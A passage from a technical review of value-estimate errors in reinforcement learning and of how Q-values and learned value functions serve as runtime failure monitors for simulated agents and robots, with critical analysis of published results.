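Ten years later, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured how much overestimation remained. They trained agents on 57 Atari games, five times per game, and subtracted the average return from the average Q-value over all completed evaluation episodes. Each evaluation phase lasted 125,000 steps and no episode could exceed 27,000, so every phase contained at least four completed episodes. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. The researchers attribute this to the older copy being too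 similar to the current network to provide an independent estimate.

Their own algorithm trains two Q-functions, each of which evaluates the other's choices. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, and its overall score was 31% higher. But the agents that overestimated least did not play best. When the two Q-functions shared no network layers, the estimates often became too low, and the overall score was only 23% higher than Double DQN's. Giving each of these separate networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed play.

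These results are in each game's own reward units, so they don't combine into a single percentage. They are also averages, which can hide large errors. Suppose a critic overestimates value by 20 in the one-fifth of states that come shortly before a failure, and underestimates it by 5 in the rest. Its average error is zero, but its estimates are far too high in the states where an alarm should go off.

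### Simulated robots

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its control program can't compare the Q-values of every action and pick the highest. Many such robots instead use an actor-critic algorithm, in which a policy network (the actor) learns to choose actions to which a second network (the critic) assigns high Q-values. Like taking a maximum, this favors actions whose Q-values happen to be too high. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that, under some basic assumptions, this leads to overestimation.

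"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested whether DDPG, then a leading actor-critic algorithm, overestimates value. Over a million training steps on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, it compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes, which started from states in the agent's stored experience. DDPG clearly overestimated on both robots. The Double DQN correction hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the old and new networks stayed nearly the same. Training two actors and two critics helped more but didn't remove the bias, since the critics shared their data and learned from each other's estimates.

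Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. In the door example, the first critic gives its preferred action a value of 11 three times out of four, and the second gives that action 11 half the time. The lower estimate is therefore 11 in three eighths of cases and 9 in the rest, which averages 9.75. Using it replaces an overestimate of 0.5 with an underestimate of 0.25.

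TD3's designers accepted the risk of underestimation because a policy avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates spread less during training than overestimates do. In their measurements, taking the lower of the two critics' estimates greatly reduced overestimation. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) reports that TD3's two critics do cause underestimation. A healthy DQN agent may therefore routinely earn less than it predicted, and a healthy TD3 agent may earn more. An operator has to measure the normal gap for each agent before treating a deviation from it as a warning.

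### Critics in policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and TRPO adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic estimated. These methods don't search for the action with the highest Q-value, so they avoid the overestimation that this search causes, but their critics can still be inaccurate.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, trained PPO and TRPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated humanoid, then tested the critics on held-out data. The critics' value estimates had a small relative error when compared with the targets that the training procedure would have set for these data, but were off by about 50% when compared with the actual returns.

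The two results can differ because the training target is only partly made of real rewards. In these experiments, a reward k steps ahead entered the target with 0.95^k of its weight in the true return, which is 60% at ten steps and less than 1% at a hundred. The critic's own earlier estimates replaced the rest. But with the discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead contributes 37% of its value to the true return. A critic can therefore fit its targets well and keep its earlier errors about distant rewards.

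On the training data, the error against the returns was small too. But a deployed agent keeps meeting new states, so the held-out error is the relevant figure. Some of the 50% may be due to chance variation in the returns. Ilyas and colleagues describe it both as an error in predicting returns and as an error in predicting the true value function. Single returns vary around the true value, so even a perfect critic would have some error against them.

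These inaccurate critics still helped training. Agents trained without one earned little more than a tenth of the reward. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that its critic is accurate. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, likewise found that these critics get stuck in poor solutions and fit the actual return poorly. They searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for a better one, which also produced policies with higher returns.

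### Agents trained only on recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can't try actions itself, which makes overestimation harder to correct. An agent that can act will eventually try an overrated action and get a lower return than expected. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that an offline agent never gets this correction, and that its training pushes the policy toward actions that are missing from the data and have mistakenly high Q-values.

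Their method, conservative Q-learning, deliberately makes the estimates pessimistic. Besides fitting the usual targets, it lowers the Q-values of actions the policy would choose and raises those of actions in the data. With a table of separate Q-values, one update gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, π is the probability that the policy takes the action, and π_data is the action's frequency in the data. Suppose the recorded robots pushed the door 90% of the time and pulled it 10%, while the new policy does each half the time. With α = 1, the Q-value for pushing rises by 0.44 and the Q-value for pulling falls by 4, so the policy's average value falls by 1.78.

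Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in any state in the data. The proof doesn't cover other states, which the policy may reach once it is deployed.

*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) compares value estimates with actual returns on three datasets of recorded Hopper runs. It takes the estimates at states sampled from the data and measures the true returns by running the learned policy in the simulator until the episode ends. Conservative Q-learning underestimated returns by an average of 62 to 143, depending on the dataset. It underestimated the return at every sampled state, and its smallest underestimate on each dataset was between 3 and 29. The paper's own method, CBOP, underestimated returns by an average of 56 to 172. On two datasets,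 CBOP's estimates were more pessimistic than Conservative Q-learning's, and its policies performed significantly better.

On the dataset where conservative Q-learning's value estimates were 62 too low on average, the estimate for one state was only 3 too low. The error therefore varied by at least 59, so an engineer couldn't correct it by adding 62 to every estimate. Errors that vary this much can also change which states look most dangerous. The penalty may cause false alarms too, because it lowers the value of unusual actions even when they are safe. But an unusual action can itself be a sign of trouble, and then the lower value would help. The averages alone are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

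### Bellman calibration

An engineer who has a badly scaled critic may be able to correct its output without retraining it. The method in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does this using single steps instead of complete returns. Its goal, Bellman calibration, is the condition mentioned earlier that the TD error averages zero among states with the same estimate. For a value estimate v, this means

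$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R+\gamma v(S')\mid v(S)=v(s)]$$

The calibration error is the root-mean-square difference between the two sides.

The simplest version of the correction groups states by their original estimate. It replaces each group's estimate with the group's average reward plus the discounted average estimate of the states that follow, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. Suppose a critic outputs only 10 and 20, and the discount factor is 0.9. States valued at 20 give an average reward of 3 and lead to other states valued at 20. States valued at 10 give an average reward of 1 and lead to each group half the time. The first pass changes 20 to 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 and 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. After many passes, the estimates settle at 30 and 26.4. An alarm threshold of 15 would separate the two groups before the correction but not after it, so the engineer would have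 to choose a new one.

If the data come from a different policy, the method reweights each step by how likely the policy of interest is to take the recorded action. It can also combine these weights with a model of the one-step targets. The combined result is correct on average if either the weights or the model is right.

Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the calibration error shrinks as the number of recorded steps grows, even if the critic's network cannot represent the true values. With a suitable number of bins, eight times as much data roughly halves the error. Their bound on the value error is weaker. It is the sum of the calibration error and the error of the best possible rescaling, multiplied by at least 1/(1−γ), so a small calibration error, like a small Bellman error, does not rule out a large value error.

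In simulations repeated 100 times, the correction worked best when the original critic was informative but had the wrong scale. In one test, the critic trained on 2,000 samples before the reward changed to 1.5 times its old value plus 2. Correcting the critic with 100 samples from after the change reduced its mean squared value error by 37%. When the distortion was a curve rather than a straight line, the reduction was only 3% to 8%.

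The correction helped less on recorded Hopper runs. Across 220 trained critics, the recommended version reduced calibration error by 21% or 23%, depending on the estimation method, while some simpler corrections increased it. For these critics, which had already trained reasonably well, better calibration barely changed the mean squared Bellman error and reduced the error in predicting each policy's overall return by only about 2%. The correction also requires rewards, so a robot without a reward sensor can't use it to adapt to a new building.

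### When estimates and returns use different scales

Sometimes a critic appears to be wrong only because its estimate and the recorded return measure different things. Training programs for Atari agents, for example, usually clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so a target worth 200 points and one worth 10 both count as 1. The critic also discounts future rewards, while the game's score doesn't. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore clip and discount the recorded rewards the same way before comparing. This makes the comparison fair but hides some failures. An agent that starts missing the 200-point targets and hits the same number of 10-point ones instead will show no gap between estimate and return.

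Rescaling causes a similar problem. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, PPO normalised its rewards and clipped them to between −10 and 10, while TRPO did neither, so the two critics' estimates for the same robot were in different units. An operator needs the scaling factors from training to compare a PPO critic's estimates with raw rewards, so engineers should save those factors with the network.

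Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, encourage exploration by adding an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for acting unpredictably. The critic's estimate includes future bonuses, but the rewards an operator records don't. If the bonus averages 0.2 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate will be about 20 higher than the recorded return in a long task, even if the critic is perfect.

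Time limits can also create a gap. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step and its critic, trained as if the task never ended, correctly predicts a discounted return of 100. If the operator stops the run after a hundred steps, the recorded return is 63. The gap of −37 comes from the missing rewards, even though the robot did nothing wrong. The usual solution is to add the discounted final estimate to the recorded rewards, which again makes the comparison depend partly on the critic. This dependence hardly mattered for Nagarajan and colleagues. In 37 of their 57 games no episode reached the limit, and in the episodes that did, the final estimate had a weight below 0.005 for more than 98% of the steps.

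The estimate may also describe a different policy from the one the operator deploys. The policy keeps changing during training, and *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) notes that earlier policies continue to influence the critic, possibly in unpredictable ways. Engineers may also remove the random exploration the agent used in training, and even a small change of this kind can matter. In the Atari game Breakout, the player must press a button to launch a new ball after losing a life. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that an agent that always chooses some other action at that moment will wait forever and score no more points. An agent that acts at random once in a thousand steps will eventually press the button and continue to score.

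## Predicting safety violations in simulation from Q-values

A monitor can use Q-values to predict failures even when they are inaccurate predictions of return, as long as they change in a recognisable way before a failure. It can learn this pattern from past runs. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor and tested it on three simulated tasks. On two of them, it predicted every safety violation, usually with most of the episode still to run. On the other, it missed about a third of the violations, and more than half of its alarms were false.

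In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. A violation occurs if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. In Mountain-Car, a car with a weak engine rocks back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb the hill on the right. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step. Crossing the left border counts as a violation and ends the episode with a reward of −200. In Highway Driving, the agent earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, for at most 30 steps. A collision brings a penalty and counts as a violation. All three agents use Double DQN, whose Q-values may still be too high.

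In Cart-Pole, the agent loses the same future reward whether the episode ends in a safety violation or because the pole falls, which this study doesn't count as a violation. An operator therefore couldn't tell from a low Q-value alone which of the two was coming. The monitor avoids this problem by learning from episodes labelled safe or unsafe.

### From Q-values to a probability

The first step is to round the Q-values. For each action a, the monitor divides the Q-value by a bucket width d and rounds up:

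$$\left\lceil\frac{Q(s,a)}{d}\right\rceil$$

Two states belong to the same abstract state if, for each action, dividing their Q-values by a constant d and rounding up gives the same number. On Cart-Pole, d is 0.11. A state with Q-values of 9.50 for left and 9.60 for right becomes (87, 88), and so does a state with 9.52 and 9.62. A state with 9.50 and 9.70 becomes (87, 89), a different abstract state.

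The rounding comes from a testing method Zolfagharian and colleagues published a year earlier. They reason that an agent that has learned the same Q-values for two states treats them as the same situation. Grouping states by the agent's preferred action would be simpler, but it would merge a state where the choice hardly matters with one where the wrong choice is disastrous.

Rounding reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 abstract ones on Cart-Pole, 247,035 to 13,171 on Mountain-Car, and 115,730 to 136 on Highway Driving. Buckets that are too wide hide differences that predict failure, while ones that are too narrow produce so many abstract states that it becomes hard to learn from them. The researchers chose the width for each task by trial and error.

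Next, the monitor turns each episode into a list with a 1 for each abstract state the agent visited and a 0 for each state it didn't. The list doesn't record the order in which the agent visited them. A second version, tested only on Highway Driving, counts how often each state occurred.

A random forest then learns to predict violations from the checklists. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of episodes. A tree reaches its prediction by applying a series of tests to the checklist. The training data contained 215 unsafe episodes out of 2,200 on Cart-Pole, 279 out of 2,200 on Mountain-Car and 222 out of 4,000 on Highway Driving.

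During a new episode, the monitor updates the checklist at every step and asks the forest for a probability of violation. It also computes a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' answers:

$$\bar p\pm1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

Here p̄ is the average answer, σ is the standard deviation and m is the number of trees. If 100 trees give an average of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.52. The study compares three rules, which raise an alarm when the upper bound, the average or the lower bound reaches 0.5. In this example, only the upper-bound rule would raise an alarm.

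The interval measures only how precisely the trees' average is estimated, although Zolfagharian and colleagues interpret it as a range for the true probability of a violation. Using 10,000 trees instead of 100 would make it a tenth as wide without giving the monitor any more information about the car or the road. In effect, the upper-bound rule is an alarm with a threshold somewhat below 50%, which drops further when the trees disagree.

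### Violations caught and time left

The researchers ran each agent for 1,000 new episodes. The alarm times in the table are for the upper-bound rule, which they recommend.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average steps left | 104.5 | 74 | 3 |
| Fewest steps left | 67 | 57 | 1 |
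| False alarms, upper bound | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| False alarms, average | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| False alarms, lower bound | 0 | 1 | 38 |

On the first two tasks, moving from the lower bound to the upper bound gave earlier warnings with relatively few extra false alarms. On Cart-Pole, it moved the average alarm from step 57 to step 41 and raised the shortest warning from 8 steps to 67, while adding 11 false alarms. On Mountain-Car, it brought the alarm forward by 23 steps and added one false alarm. On Highway Driving, it added eight false alarms but increased the average warning time only from 2.96 steps to 3.07.

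Zolfagharian and colleagues say the predictions come about halfway through the episode. On Highway Driving, the crashes that the monitor predicted happened at about step 7 on average, so a prediction made halfway through gives three steps of warning. The study's main accuracy figures for this task are for steps 10 and 15, by which point most of those crashes had probably already happened.

The researchers let every episode run to its end, so they didn't test whether an alarm could have prevented a violation. In one Mountain-Car episode they describe, the car built up so much speed that it could no longer stop before the border. An alarm after that point would have come before the violation but too late to prevent it.

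*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tests how well failures of simulated robots can be predicted while recovery is still possible. To estimate when recovery stops being possible, it restarts the policy several times from each saved state in a run. Before that point, its predictor separated eventual failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. The predictor uses the policy network's internal activations rather than value estimates, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it shows how much harder prediction can be when only warnings that come in time count.

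### How many alarms would be right

On Cart-Pole, the upper-bound rule raised 99 correct alarms and 11 false ones, so 90% of its alarms were correct. But this agent left the track in about one episode in ten, and few operators would deploy a robot that failed so often. An agent that failed less often would trigger fewer correct alarms but about as many false ones, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

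Let p be the share of episodes with a violation, r the share of violations that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is then

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)f}$$

On Cart-Pole, r is 1 and f is 11/901, or 1.2%. With one violation in 1,000 episodes, the monitor would raise one correct alarm and about 12 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for the other tasks, assuming that r and f don't change as the failure rate falls.

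| Task | Alarms right in the tests | With 1 failure in 100 | With 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | 99% | 81% | 30% |
| Cart-Pole | 90% | 45% | 8% |
| Highway Driving | 47% | 12% | 1% |

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having. On Cart-Pole, an alarm would raise the estimated risk of a violation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13. The 12 false alarms in 1,000 episodes may be acceptable if the robot only slows down for a moment, but probably not if it has to stop and wait for a technician.

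The lower-bound rule gave no false alarms on Cart-Pole, but 901 safe episodes are too few to show that it never would. A rule with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 300 would have about a 5% chance of giving none in that many episodes. If violations occurred in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, only about a quarter of that rule's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every violation.

The forest's probabilities would also need adjusting for an agent that fails less often than those in the training data. The Cart-Pole training data had about one unsafe episode for every nine safe ones. If the forest is well calibrated, an output of 50% therefore means that the evidence has raised the odds of a violation about ninefold. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes, the same evidence gives a risk of about 0.9%.

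The study's precision figures can obscure this problem. On Highway Driving, Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of 97% from step 15. This figure averages the precision of the "unsafe" and "safe" predictions, weighted by the number of episodes of each kind, and 94% of the episodes were safe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94% on recall averaged the same way.

They also report an F1 score, weighting both kinds of episode equally, that reached 85%. With 40 of the 59 crashes caught, that score corresponds to about 12 false alarms rather than 46. This is probably because the score uses only the prediction at the current step, while the count of 46 includes every safe episode in which the alarm ever went off. If so, most of the false alarms were brief. Requiring the alarm to go off several steps in a row, as Gokmen and colleagues did with their door-opening robot, might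 have removed many of them. But an average of three steps before the crash left little time to wait.

### Trading false alarms for time

The choice of threshold, like the choice among the three alarm rules, trades false alarms for warning time. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% with each rule. The lowest threshold gave earlier alarms but more false ones, while the highest gave later alarms and missed more violations. The researchers judged 50% the best compromise on all three tasks. They made these comparisons on the same 1,000 episodes per task that produced the main results, so their preferred settings may do slightly worse on new episodes.

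Later work on robot policies has combined scores to try to improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses one score for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and another for how uncertain its actions are. Raising an alarm only when both scores exceeded their thresholds greatly reduced false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. When a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment, the paper recommends raising an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold, because this catches more failures sooner.

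An operator could also update the threshold automatically after deployment, but the results depend on which episodes are used. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tried updating the threshold after every episode. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failing episodes by the time they ended. This is probably because failing episodes have high scores, so including them raises the threshold. When the threshold was updated only after successful episodes, the monitor flagged 94% of failing episodes, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

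### What the Q-values contributed

The results show that the Q-values contained information about coming violations, but not that they were accurate. If every Q-value and bucket width were multiplied by ten, the abstract states and the alarms would be the same. The forest also has no built-in assumption that low Q-values are bad. It learns which buckets tend to precede violations, and some of those could have high values.

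The Mountain-Car results suggest that some Q-values were badly wrong. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that the forest was most accurate with bucket widths anywhere from 0.5 to 1,000. An agent in this task can lose at most about 400 and never gain anything, so its returns lie between about −400 and 0. If the Q-values had stayed in that range, a width of 1,000 would have put every state in the same bucket, leaving the forest nothing to learn from. So if the reported reward and bucket widths are right, some Q-values must have been positive or below −1,000. This is an inference from the widths rather than a measurement, but it would mean that badly wrong Q-values still predicted safety violations well.

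The same forest might have done just as well without Q-values. The researchers argue that monitoring the raw state would involve larger and more complex data. This is plausible for Highway Driving, where the state has 15 numbers and there are five Q-values. But in Mountain-Car, the state has only two numbers, the car's position and speed, and there are three Q-values. The researchers could easily have tested a forest trained on rounded positions and speeds, or one trained on the outputs of an untrained network, which also vary with the state but contain no learned predictions of reward.

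Mountain-Car may also be unusually easy to predict. In its standard version, the car starts at rest at a random point near the bottom of the valley. Nothing after that is random, including the agent's choices, so the starting position determines the whole episode. With 2,200 training episodes, almost every test episode would start very close to one in the training data, and a monitor might do very well just by looking up the outcome of the nearest one. On Highway Driving, the agent can see other vehicles only within a certain range, so some of the missed crashes may have been impossible to foresee from the early steps.

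Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the random forest with single decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method, and the forest was the most accurate. They didn't compare their monitor, SMARLA, with other monitors, saying that those need access to the agent's internals, image inputs or a model of the environment. But an alarm based only on the highest Q-value would need none of these, and comparing SMARLA with it would have shown whether the classifier adds anything to the simplest value alarm. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that monitors based on a learned model of the environment did better than the alternatives tested, especially those that, like SMARLA, have no such model.

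The study appears to have no independent replication. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) reports the same experiments on the same three tasks.

The training and test episodes also came from the same agent in the same environment, so the results provide little evidence of how well the monitor would work if either changed. When the agent reaches an abstract state that never occurred in the training data, the monitor ignores that state and uses the rest of the checklist. This worked in the tests, where such states were rare. In a changed environment they could become common, and the monitor would then be ignoring the clearest sign of the change. The researchers mention stopping the agent as an alternative, but that could cause many more false alarms.

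A designer can avoid using a classifier by choosing a reward that makes the value itself a measure of risk. *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (2018) uses a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of a collision within a set time. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses Q-values directly, treating a lower value as a higher risk when deciding whether to intervene. The paper argues that this avoids unnecessary interventions because the Q-value reflects the driving policy's ability, which a rule based only on the traffic situation ignores. But without a classifier to learn which values precede a crash, an error in the value estimate directly affects the alarm.

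## Value estimates as failure warnings on robots

A robot that works from camera images is harder to monitor than a simulated car with two state variables. Doors and tables look different in every room, and the robot usually has no sensor that measures how well the task is going. Robotics researchers have therefore trained value estimates on recorded runs, either alongside a policy trained to imitate people or after the policy was finished. In the main studies, none of the estimates came from a critic used to train the policy by reinforcement learning, so the results are only weak evidence about an agent's own critic.

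### An alarm for door-opening robots

Gokmen and colleagues wanted one remote operator to supervise several door-opening robots, which is practical only if each robot signals when it needs help. People watching a single robot had proved unreliable at stopping it just before a failure. They stepped in too early because the robot's movements looked strange, or too late because a safe situation turned dangerous within moments.

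The network summarises each depth image in 256 numbers. One branch turns these numbers into movements of the arm and base, and another turns them into a value estimate. The movement branch learns only from about 2,900 successful human demonstrations. The value branch also learns from three quarters of the labelled runs of earlier policies, including failures. Both branches train the shared layers, so failed runs also affect the features the policy uses.

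The researchers compared this estimate with a plain classifier that predicts success or failure. The classifier is trained with the same label on every frame of a failed run, including the first few seconds, when nothing has gone wrong yet. The value estimate has an easier target, because the final reward of −1 counts for less the further away it is. For example, with a discount factor of 0.98 per frame and ten frames a second, the target in a run that ends in a collision is −0.13 ten seconds before the end and −0.67 two seconds before. The network therefore doesn't have to predict the collision from the robot's approach to the door, but the discounting also delays the alarm.

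The researchers tried discounting by elapsed time, by the robot's movement and by change in the camera image. They tested each version on the remaining quarter of the recorded runs, more than 2,000 real attempts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73% | 74% | 0.73 |
| Value, discounted by time | 82% | 81% | 0.81 |
| Value, discounted by movement | 84% | 79% | 0.82 |
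| Value, discounted by image change | 86% | 81% | 0.83 |

Gokmen and colleagues suggest that time-based discounting worked slightly worse because it requires the network to assign different values to the many nearly identical images a stuck robot records.

Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that about a third of the runs failed and that the classifier had a false-alarm rate of about 14%. The best value estimate had half that rate and also caught more failures. However, an ideal classifier of this kind would output the chance of success from each frame, which is a value estimate without discounting. The comparison is therefore better evidence for discounting than for value estimates in general.

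The test was also easier than real use. The researchers chose the alarm's thresholds on the same runs they used to report its performance. They scored each run as a whole, so an alarm could count as correct even if it came after the robot had hit the door frame. They don't report how far ahead of failures the alarm went off.

The recordings came from earlier policies, while the policy that Gokmen and colleagues deployed with the alarm succeeded on 85% of attempts. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about two thirds of the alarms on that policy would be correct. The share could be lower because the value estimate was learned from weaker policies and may be too low in situations the new policy can handle.

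All the runs used the task the network had trained on, in more than 50 meeting rooms across four buildings. The researchers don't report keeping any room out of the training data, so the alarm's performance on an unfamiliar door is unknown.

### Giving up on an attempt that falls behind

A robot can also respond to an alarm by trying again, as Du and colleagues' robot does when its value estimate shows too little progress over the last second. The value function is a separate network that takes only camera images as input. This is because a network that also received the arm's position might have based its progress estimate on that position, even if the gripper was empty.

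The network gives a probability for each of 50 levels of progress, each covering 2% of the task. To avoid needless retries, the robot gives up only if an optimistic estimate of its recent progress, the average estimated change plus two standard deviations, is too low. Suppose a demonstration takes ten seconds, so the robot should complete 10% of the task every second. If the estimated change over a second is 2% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the optimistic estimate is 8% and the robot withdraws its arm. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate is 12% and the robot carries on.

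The rule treats the later estimate as a correction to the earlier one. Suppose the robot reaches for a handle that looks easy to grip but is slippery, and the gripper closes on nothing. The earlier estimate came from an image that didn't show the handle was slippery, and the later one reflects the empty gripper. Du and colleagues conclude that the earlier estimate was too high for this strategy and that the robot should try another.

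The later estimate can still cause a missed failure. An unfamiliar scene can make the network less certain, which increases the standard deviation and may make the optimistic figure too high to trigger a retry. In the experiments, though, unfamiliar mistakes were usually easy to detect.

After withdrawing its arm, the robot samples several possible movements from the policy. It picks the one that stays furthest from the positions where earlier attempts failed.

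In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a shower caddy while an invisible barrier blocked some of the places where it could grip. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would have had nothing to detect at first, but the robot stopped making progress. In other tests, a simulated robot and a real one lifted objects, including some that weren't in the demonstrations. The researchers made the real task harder by wrapping the gripper and three awkward objects in slippery plastic.

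The method raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on the real robot. It also more than doubled the success rate at opening a tool cabinet in the same set-up as the demonstrations, although the researchers lost access to the equipment before finishing these tests. Each real-robot figure comes from 20 trials, which is enough to make a 50-point gain convincing but too few to distinguish reliably between similar versions of the method.

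Any robot that retries gets more chances to succeed, so these gains don't prove that the value estimate was a good guide to when to give up. Du and colleagues therefore also tested a robot that withdrew its arm at fixed intervals. The table gives the average number of steps the simulated robot needed to lift an object, counting each failure as the maximum number of steps.

| Objects | No retries | Retries at fixed intervals | Retries on value alarm | Value alarm, avoiding past failures |
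|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the demonstrations | 171 | 184 | 160 | 136 |
| New | 198 | 202 | 172 | 172 |
| New and difficult | 246 | 232 | 192 | 177 |

Retrying at fixed intervals saved almost no time on average, while retrying when the value estimate triggered an alarm saved about 30 steps. The value estimate therefore provided useful information about when to retry, including on new objects.

The researchers don't report how many of the alarms were correct. A false alarm did little harm in these tests, because the robot only had to lift its arm and reach again, and the time this took didn't count toward the 400-step limit.

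### Predicting failures of vision-language-action models

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested whether TD learning produces better failure predictors for vision-language-action models. Their predictors are all separate networks. Some take the policy's internal activations as input, and others take only the probabilities the policy assigns to its possible movements.

The main baseline was SAFE, another group's 2025 failure detector, which also uses internal activations. Its recurrent version, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, learns to predict the final outcome at every step. The best predictor of success is the policy's value function, so this version also estimates value, and the comparison is between two ways of learning the same quantity.

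Suppose a robot carries a cup safely for 29 steps and drops it on the 30th. SAFE's training labels all 30 steps as part of a failure. TD learning instead trains each prediction to match the next one, and only the last prediction to match the outcome. If the robot usually succeeds from situations like the one at step 29, the predicted chance of success can stay high at that step and fall when the cup drops. In the examples Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot, recurrent networks trained with TD learning reacted more sharply to changes in the robot's behaviour.

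The simulated data were 500 runs of each of four policies on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long household tasks. The policies' success rates ranged from 52% to 91%. The real data were 532 runs of a WidowX robot arm on eight tasks and 780 runs of a Franka arm on 13 tasks. The researchers repeated each experiment with 21 random splits of the data, each time holding two or three tasks out of training. The table compares results on the held-out tasks for the recurrent version of SAFE and the same network trained by TD learning.

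| Policy and robot | Brier score, SAFE | Brier score, TD | AUROC, SAFE | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

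TD learning improved the Brier score in five of the six comparisons but clearly improved AUROC in only two. Tuning may explain part of this difference, because the researchers chose the TD networks' settings by Brier score and SAFE's by AUROC. The results also depended heavily on which tasks were held out of training. For π0, the standard deviation of AUROC across the splits was 0.21 for SAFE and 0.11 for TD learning.

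The effect of TD learning also depended on the network. With a simpler network that had no memory of earlier steps, TD learning improved the Brier score in five of six comparisons but lowered AUROC in all six. With a recurrent network that used only the policy's action probabilities, it improved both measures in all five comparisons. For OpenVLA in simulation, this recurrent network had the highest AUROC of any method tested, 0.73. Because it doesn't need the policy's internal activations, it would be useful to an operator who rents a policy and can't inspect its internals.

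Some of the good Brier scores are less impressive when compared with a constant prediction. UniVLA succeeded on 91% of its runs, so always predicting a 91% chance of success would score about 0.085 if the held-out tasks were equally easy, which is better than the TD network's 0.100. On the Franka arm, where exactly half of the recorded runs were failures, always predicting 50% would score 0.25. SAFE did worse than that, and TD learning did somewhat better.

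The evidence for early warning comes mostly from the simulation. AUROC is measured only up to the length of a task's shortest run, which in the simulation is usually a quick success, so the predictors have to tell failures from successes while many runs are still going. But the real-robot runs of each task all had the same length, so the test covered the whole recording, and a predictor could get credit for detecting a dropped object after it had landed. The recordings also came from SAFE's developers, and no predictor stopped a live robot.

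Even in simulation, the two training methods had similar Brier scores early in the runs, perhaps because many of the failures hadn't started yet. The advantage of TD learning appeared later.

The predictors worked on new tasks in a familiar setting, but one of them failed almost completely on a different robot. The researchers trained it on simulated OpenVLA runs and tested it on OpenVLA runs with the WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the same kind of predictor trained on WidowX data. Its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

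An operator can also use the estimate to choose better actions before anything goes wrong. On three new simulated tasks, the researchers sampled ten actions at each step, simulated the result of each, and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of success. This raised OpenVLA's success rate to 55%, which the paper reports as a 13% improvement. With a predictor trained directly on outcomes, the success rate was 50%. A real robot would need a model that predicts the result of each action, because it can't undo one action to try another.

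### Detectors that don't estimate value

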